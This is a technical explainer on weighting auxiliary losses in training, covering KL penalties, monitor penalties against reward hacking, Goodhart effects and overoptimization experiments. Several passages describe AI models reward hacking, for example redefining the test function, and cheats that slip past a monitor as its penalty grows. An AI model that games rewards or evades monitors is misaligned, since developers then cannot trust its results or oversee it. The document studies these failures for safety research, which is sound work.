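# How the weight on an auxiliary oversight loss affects task performance and the property it is meant to secure

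## Weighted training objectives and how their effects are measured

An auxiliary loss is a term that developers add to a machine learning model's training objective to secure something other than success at the task. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so as to lower one quantity, the loss. If the loss counts only errors on the task, training favours whatever reduces errors, and that can include cheating on the tests or leaning on accidents of the data. Developers who also care how a model gets its answers add a second term, and a number, the weight, sets how much that term counts:

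L = L_task + λ · L_aux

When the weight λ on the auxiliary loss is 0, training optimizes only the task loss. At λ = 1, lowering the auxiliary loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the task loss by 0.1, and at λ = 10 the reduction is ten times as large.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response and receives a numerical reward R, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The extra term has a minus sign because training now maximises an objective instead of minimising a loss. The objective is R − λ · (monitor score) when the penalty comes from a detector of bad behaviour, or R − β · KL when the aim is to keep the model close to an earlier version. The weight on KL is conventionally written as β.

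### Four kinds of auxiliary term

A KL penalty raises a model's loss as it moves away from a reference model, usually the version from which training began. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says the penalty is meant to limit language drift, forgotten skills, and overoptimization, which is training on a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving. KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the trained model's outputs. If the next word is "yes" or "no", and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Two identical models would have a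 divergence of 0. Because the average is over the trained model's own outputs, the penalty is largest when that model produces text the reference would almost never write.

Rationale matching trains a model to base its answer on the evidence a person or a teacher model marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the objective as L_cls + λ · L_expl. The first term counts wrong classifications. The second compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with the words people highlighted. In a film review that calls the acting superb, an annotator would mark "superb", and the second term would discourage the model from judging the review by the studio's name.

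An interpretability regularizer is meant to make a model's internal workings easier to understand, often by keeping few of them active at once. A common form is L_task + λ · Σ|aᵢ|, where each aᵢ is the activity of one internal unit. The sum penalizes every active unit, so training switches off those that contribute little, leaving fewer parts for a person studying the model to explain.

A monitor penalty is a deduction applied when a monitor flags the model's behaviour. Its main use so far is against reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the model receives only a lower number. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu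 and Qu, 2026) also tries adding λ · P to the loss, where P is the monitor's output and λ is its weight. Training can then calculate, through the monitor, which changes inside the model would lower P.

### What a sweep should record

Researchers measure the effect of the weight by running a sweep, in which they train the same model several times at different weights and hold everything else fixed. Plotting an outcome against the weight gives a dose-response curve. Three outcomes are worth plotting. The first is task performance on data or tests not used in training. The second is the auxiliary score that training optimizes, such as how often the monitor raises a flag. The third is the target property, which is what the overseer wants, measured by a method that played no part in training.

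The last two are easy to confuse because they usually agree at the start. The hypothetical sweep below, of a model that writes code under a monitor penalty, shows how they can diverge.

| Weight λ | Problems solved honestly | Responses the monitor flags | Responses that really cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 18% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 35% |
| 10 | 41% | 1% | 48% |

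As the weight rises from 0.1 to 10, the flag rate falls from 18% to 1%, but actual cheating doubles. A developer who saw only the flags would choose a weight of 10 and get the worst model in the table.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The monitor's score is a measurable proxy for honesty. Before training, a model's low-scoring responses tend to be honest. Training then reinforces whatever lowers the score, including some kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

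In a similar case, involving rationale matching, Ferreira and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier so that the attention in its top layer matched human highlights. Agreement between that attention and the highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. Agreement measured by DecompX, a method that traces contributions through the whole network and wasn't used in training, went from 58.5 to 58.4. Another whole-network method showed a rise from 59.0 to 64.5, so the training was perhaps not wholly cosmetic, but most of the improvement was in the top-layer attention that the loss targeted. The two whole-network methods disagree, which is a reason not to trust either too far.

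Researchers can sometimes check the target property directly when it concerns reward hacking. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a model can cheat by redefining the function that runs its tests, and the researchers can detect this without using the monitor. They measure task performance with the loophole closed, so that cheating is not counted as a solution.

### Shapes of the curve

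Changing the weight on an auxiliary loss can have little effect. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026), a study of statistical inference with neural networks, reports that its auxiliary term was similarly effective at every relative weight from 1 to 16, so there was little to gain from a finer search within that range.

An outcome can also rise or fall steadily as the weight increases. When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 100, the explanation loss went down and the classification loss went up. Plotting two such outcomes against each other, with one point per weight, helps show the trade-off frontier, which is the set of points where one goal can improve only if the other gets worse. The choice among weights on the frontier depends on priorities, but a weight off the frontier is a worse choice because another weight can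 improve one goal without harming the other. In the invented table, λ = 0.1 beats every other weight on both honest solutions and real cheating, so the other three rows are off the frontier.

A third possibility is that increasing the weight has little effect until it passes a threshold, and a marked effect after that. Wong and colleagues found that their lightest penalties did not reduce reward hacking, while heavier ones did. If they had tested only the lightest penalties, the monitor would have appeared useless.

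A final possibility is a sweet spot, an intermediate weight that gives a better outcome than both lower and higher weights. It can be proved that neither training loss would have a sweet spot if training always reached the exact optimum. But task performance on new data and the target property are different quantities, and they can improve and then worsen as the weight increases.

Chance can also easily make a middle weight look best. *MC-DeTra* (Diuzhev and Yudin, 2026) trains a model to forecast where vehicles will move, with an auxiliary term that aligns each vehicle's predicted heading with its predicted motion. At weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.50 on this term, one measure of forecast error was 2.7015, 2.6982 and 2.7158. The error at the middle weight was about 0.1% lower than with no penalty, but each weight was run only once, and the paper claims no statistical significance. Distinguishing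 such a dip from chance requires several runs at every weight, with different random starting conditions (seeds).

### Why the same weight can be a different dose

The weight λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss it multiplies. Suppose one auxiliary loss ranges from 0 to 0.01 and another from 0 to 50. With λ = 0.1, reducing the first from its maximum to zero lowers the total loss by 0.001, while doing the same for the second lowers it by 5. A change of units alone can change the scale, since a squared error computed in centimetres is 10,000 times the same error computed in metres.

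Size alone is a rough guide, since a loss that stays at 50 whatever the parameters do exerts no pull. What moves a model is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The length of the list, its norm, shows how hard the loss pushes. The effective dose can therefore be defined as a ratio:

effective dose = λ · ‖gradient of L_aux‖ / ‖gradient of L_task‖

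If the auxiliary gradient has norm 0.02, the task gradient has norm 0.5 and the auxiliary loss weight λ is 5, the weighted auxiliary gradient has norm 0.1. The dose, which is the ratio of this norm to the task gradient's norm, is therefore 0.2.

Diuzhev and Yudin measured this ratio in the layers that all their losses share, relative to the gradient of the forecasting loss. The ratio was 35% for a term that predicts which parts of the road are occupied, which had a weight of 0.30. It was 6.4% for a term that reconstructs each vehicle's past path, which had a weight of 0.05. The heading term had five times that weight, 0.25, but its ratio was only 0.02%. Ranking the last two terms by their nominal weights would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

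Gaps this wide are not unusual. *Chain-of-Look Spatial Reasoning for Dense Surgical Instrument Counting* (2026) reports auxiliary gradients 1,000 to 4,000 times weaker than the main one under equal weights. Varying the weight on such terms from 0.1 to 10 would probably show little effect, simply because the auxiliary gradients would still be far weaker than the main one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead chose weights to make four monitors push roughly equally hard, and those weights ranged from 0.00813 to 16. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, Shitara and Ochiai (2026) calculated that at a shared weight of 25, one loss initially pushed about 150 times as hard as another.

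A penalty's influence relative to the main loss can also change during training, even when its weight is fixed. *CARE-WM* (2026), which concerns models that predict how a simulated environment will unfold, kept the weight at 0.09 throughout. The weighted penalty and the prediction loss had gradients of about equal size in the first five passes through the data. Late in training, the penalty's gradient was typically 1.4 times as large because the prediction gradient had shrunk faster.

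The ratio does not account for direction, so it cannot show whether an auxiliary term helps or hinders the task. It also depends on where it is measured. In MC-DeTra, doubling the heading weight from 0.25 to 0.50 made forecasts worse, although the term had negligible influence on the shared layers at either weight. Either the term acted in later layers, as the researchers suspect, or the difference was noise.

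For a KL penalty, where the term enters matters as much as its weight β. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts the older practice of subtracting β · KL from the reward with the newer one of adding it to the loss. Developers estimate KL from sampled text, and the simplest estimate is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for that text. Shah and colleagues show that this estimate gives the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss its gradient averages zero at any β, so setting β = 1 there would add some noise but no penalty.

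### How GRPO rescales the reward

Many of the experiments on language models use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and a grader gives each a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

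Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, no matter how wrong the responses were.

This arithmetic changes the effect of a monitor penalty in the reward. In a hypothetical group of four responses, one solves the problem honestly and earns 1. Another cheats and would also earn 1, but the monitor flags it, so its reward falls to 1 − λ. The other two fail honestly and earn 0.

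| Weight λ | Honest solution | Flagged cheat | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.74 | −1.72 | 0.49 |

At λ = 0.5, the penalty halves the cheat's reward, but training still makes the cheat more common because its reward remains above the group's average. Its advantage becomes negative only when λ exceeds two thirds. At λ = 10, the penalty widens the spread of rewards so much that an honest solution has barely more advantage than an honest failure, and training encourages both. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the general problem that when several rewards share one denominator, those on a large scale can dominate it.

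If all four responses had passed the tests and the monitor had flagged one, the advantages would be −1.73 for the flagged response and 0.58 for each of the others, for any λ above zero. The effect of a fixed weight thus varies from prompt to prompt. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out the same loss of scale in a group of two, where total rewards of 0 and 1 yield the same advantages as 0 and 2. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which preserves the difference in scale. A KL penalty in the loss is not rescaled, because GRPO adds it after computing the advantages.

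For penalties inside the reward, Wong and colleagues propose a measure of the penalty's relative size called monitor reward dominance. It is the absolute size of the monitor's penalty divided by the size of the other rewards, here those for format and correctness, averaged over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerges. The measure is simple to compute and allows comparison between monitors that penalize responses at different rates. However, it does not reflect how the penalty varies within a group of responses. A monitor that penalized every response equally would have high dominance but no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

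## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

If training always found the exact minimum of its objective, raising the weight on an auxiliary loss could never increase that loss and could never reduce the task loss. The proof needs only two inequalities. Let model 1 minimise L + λ₁·A and model 2 minimise L + λ₂·A, where L is the task loss, A is the auxiliary loss, and λ₂ is greater than λ₁, with neither weight negative. Each model does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

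L₁ + λ₁·A₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁·A₂

L₂ + λ₂·A₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂·A₁

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling L₁ + L₂ leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(A₂ − A₁) ≤ 0. Because λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, A₂ cannot exceed A₁. The top inequality then gives L₁ − L₂ ≤ λ₁(A₂ − A₁) ≤ 0, so L₂ cannot be lower than L₁.

The same inequalities imply that the task loss rises by between λ₁ and λ₂ times the fall in auxiliary loss. For example, if a developer raises the weight from 1 to 2 and the auxiliary loss falls by 0.1, the task loss rises by between 0.1 and 0.2.

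*Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gives this argument for a penalty on the size of a model's coefficients, and *Consistent information criteria for regularized regression and loss-based learning problems* (2024) proves the same ordering for any two functions. The argument requires only that both models are exact minimisers over the same set of possible models, so it applies whether they are straight lines or neural networks.

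A sweet spot must therefore have a different source. One possibility is a gap between what developers train and what they measure. A penalty that stops a model from memorising noise in its training data can raise the training loss and still improve accuracy on new data, and a monitor's score can keep falling after honesty has stopped improving. The other is imperfect optimisation, where training settles on a worse model than the best one available and the penalty happens to lead it to a better one.

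Imperfect optimisation may explain a result in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026). The method adjusts the random noise an image generator starts from so that its images score higher on a learned reward called ImageReward. With exact optimisation, the reward would be highest with no KL penalty (β = 0). But the reward gain was 0.189 at β = 0, 0.250 at β = 0.01 and 0.143 at β = 0.1, and it almost vanished at β = 1. The paper's explanation is that a small penalty prevents shifts that are too large away from the starting distribution. However, the reported spreads of the first two gains are about 0.10 and 0.09, so chance could also explain the difference between them.

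### Why the outcome can jump

The proof establishes which way the two losses move as the weight changes, but not how smoothly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which they jump from one extreme to the other. The model is described by a single number x between 0 and π/2, with task loss cos x and auxiliary loss sin x. For every weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the task loss is 0 and the auxiliary loss is 1, and for every weight above 1, it is at x = 0, where the values are reversed. The point x = π/4 is a compromise on the trade-off frontier, with both losses at about 0.71, but no weight selects it. At λ = 1, for example, its total loss is about 1.41, compared with 1 at either extreme.

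Each achievable pair of losses is a point on a graph with task loss on one axis and auxiliary loss on the other. Pairs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin until it only just touches the achievable set. Changing the weight λ tilts the line. If the frontier bows in towards the origin (a convex frontier), the point of contact moves along it gradually as the line tilts. If the frontier bulges outwards, the last contact is always at one end or the other, and a tiny change in tilt can switch the ends. As Ramirez and colleagues note, varying λ can recover every trade-off when the losses and the set of models are convex, but that guarantee rarely applies in deep learning.

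Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, point out that real frontiers probably mix both kinds of curve, and that the starting point of training then matters too. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so in the example above it ends at x = 0 from any start below arctan λ and at x = π/2 from any start above it. If random starts are spread evenly over the range, about 30% of runs end at x = 0 when λ = 0.5 and about 70% do when λ = 2. The average auxiliary loss therefore falls gradually, from about 0.70 to 0.30, although each run ends with a loss of either 0 or 1. A dose-response curve that shows only averages over seeds could hide this split between runs.

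Jumps also limit what a sweep can rule out, because a good compromise may exist even if no weight produces it. In a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, Ramirez and colleagues found that every weight in their sweep produced a model that either violated the requirement or overshot it and lost accuracy.

### The exact solution under a KL penalty

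For a KL penalty, theory gives the whole curve. Suppose training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, and suppose it can set the probability of every response freely. The best distribution is

p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for response y, r(y) is the proxy reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann, or Gibbs, distribution from physics.

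The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) is short. For any distribution q, substituting the formula for p into the definition of KL divergence gives

average reward under q − β·KL(q, p_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(q, p)

The term β·ln Z is the same for every q. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest only at q = p. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this solution exists provided the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model is finite. This always holds if the reward has an upper limit.

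The formula contains the reward only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one response scores a point more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

This steepness can look like a threshold. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if only a fraction p of the reference model's responses earn any reward, and the largest reward is R, the optimum shifts at most (exp(R/β) − 1)·p of the total probability away from where the reference puts it. For a task that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success, the exact formula gives a success rate of 0.3% at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1, so a sweep that stopped at β = 1 would make the reward look useless.

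There is no true jump in this case, because the trade-off between average reward and KL divergence is convex when probabilities can vary freely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds similar smoothing in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with an error-prone grader. Without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers goes to 0 if the grader is better than chance and to 1 if it is worse. With any positive β, training instead settles at a stable mixture of right and wrong answers, although the mixture can be almost entirely wrong if the grader is bad and β is tiny.

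### A worked example

Suppose a model can give three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have a reference probability of 0.90 and earn a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Good responses have a probability of 0.09 and earn 1 on both. Exploitative responses have a probability of 0.01 and earn a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploitative | Proxy reward | True reward | KL |
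|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 71% | 21% | 7% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.455 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.334 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.46 | −0.33 | 2.48 |

At β = 0.91, the unnormalised weight of a good response is 0.09 times exp(1/0.91), or about 0.27. The weight of an exploitative response is 0.01 times exp(2/0.91), or about 0.09. The weight of ordinary responses stays at 0.90. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.26, gives the percentages in the table.

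As β falls, true reward rises at first because good responses start out nine times as common as exploitative ones. But lowering β multiplies the odds of an exploitative response by more than the odds of a good one, and the two are equally likely at β = 0.455. True reward peaks at about 0.144, near β = 0.82, and below about β = 0.53 the model is worse than it was before training. Proxy reward rises throughout, as the monotonicity result requires, so the proxy column doesn't show where true reward starts to fall.

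The formula also covers a monitor penalty if β stays fixed while λ rises. If the monitor gives a yes-or-no flag, the penalty multiplies the odds of any flagged response relative to any unflagged one by exp(−λ/β). As long as the monitor flags a larger share of cheats than of honest responses, cheating falls steadily as λ rises, towards a floor equal to the share of cheats among the responses the monitor passes. If a sweep shows cheating returning at high weights, the cause must be something this account leaves out, such as a graded monitor score or training that misses the exact optimum. A graded score can cause cheating to return when subtle cheats get slightly lower suspicion scores than honest work, because a moderate weight removes the blatant cheats but a heavy one favours the subtle cheats over honest responses.

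### When true reward has only one peak

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that true reward can change direction at most once. Their theorem concerns methods that choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n acts like a smaller β. Best-of-Poisson does the same with a random number of responses. When proxy rewards are evenly spread, its results come very close to the exact KL-penalised solution.

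According to the theorem, as the pressure increases, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. It assumes that proxy scores have been converted to evenly spread ranks, that true reward is bounded, and that more pressure always shifts the chosen responses towards higher ranks in a regular way.

The theorem needs a stronger assumption than bounded true reward, as a small change to the worked example shows. If 0.00001 of the exploit's probability is moved to a fourth response with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2, expected true reward is 0.14 at β = 0.91, −0.60 at β = 0.23 and +0.49 at β = 0.145. Expected true reward therefore changes direction twice as β falls, even though the KL-penalised solution belongs to a family that the theorem is meant to cover. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with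 optimisation pressure.

The conclusion does hold if true reward has a single peak when plotted against proxy rank. More selection pressure moves weight towards higher ranks, which raises expected true reward while most of that weight falls on ranks where true reward is still climbing. Once most of it falls on ranks where true reward is declining, further pressure moves even more weight there, so expected true reward keeps falling. Expected true reward may already be at its peak before any selection, in which case every n above 1 lowers it.

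Theory also predicts where the turn occurs. Under the exact KL-penalised solution, the rate at which expected true reward changes as 1/β rises equals the covariance between true reward and proxy reward among the model's current responses. Raising 1/β therefore increases expected true reward as long as responses with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and the turn comes when the covariance reaches zero. In the worked example, the covariance starts at 0.06, reaches zero at β = 0.82 and is −0.32 at β = 0.455.

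Khalaf and colleagues derive a matching condition for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(proxy reward/temperature). A high temperature makes the choice almost random, and a very low one reproduces ordinary best-of-n. With n fixed, the covariance between true reward and proxy rank must be zero at any temperature that maximises true reward. For small n, the exact condition uses the covariance within each batch of candidates, averaged over batches, and their algorithm computes it this way. They tested the condition on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. When only the top 5% were reversed, the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

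*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also argues that an intermediate temperature is best for a given n. Assuming bounded rewards and bounded proxy error, it derives an upper bound on the improvement in true reward, in which one term favours a low temperature and another a high one. This is weaker support than it seems, because a bound can have an intermediate optimum even when the quantity it bounds does not. The paper's experiment is more persuasive because, with a weak reward model, performance fell at large n and softer selection reduced the drop.

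*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more broadly that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, misspecified goal tends towards catastrophic outcomes, but that limited pressure towards such a goal can still be useful. Its "Goldilocks' Law" assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, a KL term that keeps the system near the best policies available without any information, and that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, however little information the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some positive amount of pressure improve on the starting point. This is unsurprising given the covariance rule, because a proxy with even a slight positive relation to true reward helps at first. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so it gives a developer no assurance about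 a particular reward model.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Rewards in the worked example are capped. Without a cap, the outcome at low β depends on how often the proxy's errors are very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns.

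They show that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, with a finite average, then some models achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose that proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that a new model behaves like the reference except that one response in 100,000 scores above a million. Its average reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

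If true utility is light-tailed, a model this close to the reference has almost the same utility. The KL penalty therefore hardly limits how much the model exploits errors in the reward, and it does nothing to make the resulting model useful. The exact solution also fails here because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so raising the weight does not help. This result does not assume that errors are independent of utility.

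The result for light tails is more hopeful, but it needs stronger assumptions. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then expected utility at the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. When both follow normal distributions, expected utility rises by the variance of utility divided by β. With a variance of 1 for utility and 4 for error, four fifths of the gain in proxy reward is error, but the remaining fifth is utility and keeps growing as β falls. A weaker penalty is therefore always better, and the curve has no peak at an intermediate β.

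These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the error is zero on average at every level of utility, but only middling responses have any error at all. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then mostly finds middling responses whose error happens to raise their score, and utility levels off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) link whether overoptimization is useless or harmful to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In the cases it analyses, overoptimization does harm when the error is heavy-tailed, and among heavy-tailed errors, those with somewhat lighter tails reduce the true goal faster. With light-tailed errors, the true goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the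 proxy falls to zero.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Their search for unusual text with very high scores found only modest rewards, for text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13. They did not search every possible text, so the scores could still be heavy-tailed. Because experiments with a known true reward do find overoptimization, they think that independence fails in practice. The heavy-tail result does not apply to a grader that awards only 0 or 1, but the worked example shows that an ordinary peak and decline can still occur with a bounded reward.

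### What the exact solutions leave out

Every rule for locating a peak uses the true reward, which developers usually lack, so applying these rules requires at least a sample of true-reward scores for calibration. The KL formula also does not cover rationale matching or interpretability regularizers. For those, theory provides the monotonicity result and the warning about jumps, but whether a lower auxiliary loss brings better reasons or clearer internal workings depends on what the network learns, which only experiments can show.

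Real training also explores by sampling. The fourth response in the modified example has a probability of only 0.00001, but it greatly changes the exact optimum at low β. A run that drew 10,000 responses from the reference model would have about a 10% chance of sampling it at least once. A run can miss rare exploits in the same way, so it may reach the predicted decline only after much longer training, or never. The number of training steps can therefore matter as much as β.

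Finally, a network may be unable to represent the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution is the reference model restricted to correct answers, which preserves the variety among those answers. If the network cannot produce that distribution, training must choose among those it can produce, and at a small β a slight advantage in correctness can outweigh a large loss of variety. For example, if a varied model is right 97% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model, and a repetitive one is right 98% of the time at a divergence of 20, the objective favours the repetitive model whenever β is below about 0.0005. This prediction of collapse is qualitative, and the paper does not give the β at which a given network would begin to show it.

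## KL penalties tested against a known true reward

Experimenters can find where true reward peaks as the KL penalty weakens if they define the true reward themselves. They take a large reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a score for a response, and treat its scores as the true reward. They use this "gold" model in place of human judges to label the better response in each of many pairs. They then train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels and optimize a language model against the proxy alone. Because the gold model can score any response with little effort, they can plot proxy reward and true reward throughout training and see where they diverge.

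### The penalty as early stopping

Most later experiments of this kind follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most learned from 90,000 labelled pairs. As training raised the proxy reward, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

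One riddle from the best-of-n experiments, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how the proxy and gold scores can diverge. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole that scored well on both, so the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

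For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold reward with a simple law. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and set the gold reward at the start to zero. Then

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold reward rises, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The slope of the curve is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

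d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gold reward at the peak is b times this distance. It falls back to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak's value of d and 7.4 times its KL.

Because b appears in an exponent, small improvements in the proxy have large effects. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.5, at a KL of about 55. If b falls to 0.15, the peak doubles to 3.0 and moves to a KL of about 400. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The law is an empirical fit with no theoretical derivation, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

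To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a proxy of the same size at several values of β. The runs all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a higher β only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which fits the theory, since the exact KL-penalised solution has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward. They concluded that the penalty's effect on gold reward resembled early stopping, and they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

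Under these conditions, a sweep over β could still show that an intermediate β gives the best final model, if an unpenalised run goes past the peak in gold reward and a heavily penalised run stops short of it. A developer could get an equally good model, though, by training without a penalty and stopping at the right step. Tuning β would help the developer choose how far to train, but it wouldn't change the trade-off frontier between gold reward and KL.

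Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. The model was also still restrained at β = 0, because they trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself and so indirectly slows its drift from the starting point. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

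KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance measured with one method does not reliably apply to the other.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO (direct preference optimization) train directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The parameter β controls how closely the model stays tied to a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods also deteriorate at large KL divergences, often before one full pass through the data.

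### Distance from the start and accuracy of the proxy

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain why gold reward falls, because they slow its rise without reversing it. Gao and colleagues therefore suspected that the proxy is inaccurate on responses unlike those it was trained on, but they did not test this directly.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, offer some direct evidence. They collected the responses a model produced during training and labelled a response "unsupported" if it contained a token (a word or part of a word) that would practically never occur at that point in the proxy's training data. They then paired each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and the gold model ranked the same one higher. On supported responses, the two agreed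 72% to 76% of the time over three runs, about as often as on ordinary test data. On unsupported responses, they agreed 58% to 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

This suggests a weakness in the KL penalty. It penalizes the model for moving away from where it started, but the proxy's accuracy need not depend only on that distance. A penalty strong enough to keep the model out of nearby regions where the proxy is inaccurate also keeps it out of more distant regions where the proxy is accurate.

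Dai and colleagues propose penalizing only responses that the proxy's training data doesn't support. They give the proxy a second output that predicts the next token in that data. When the language model picks a token whose predicted probability is below a threshold, training assigns that choice a very low value, and other tokens keep their ordinary value. In their experiments the gold model had 8 billion parameters, the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion, and training began from Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model. Under KL penalties of several strengths, gold reward stopped rising reliably at fairly short distances from the starting model, while under their method it kept rising at larger ones. Their method therefore changed the frontier of gold reward against distance, which changing β in Gao's experiment did not do.

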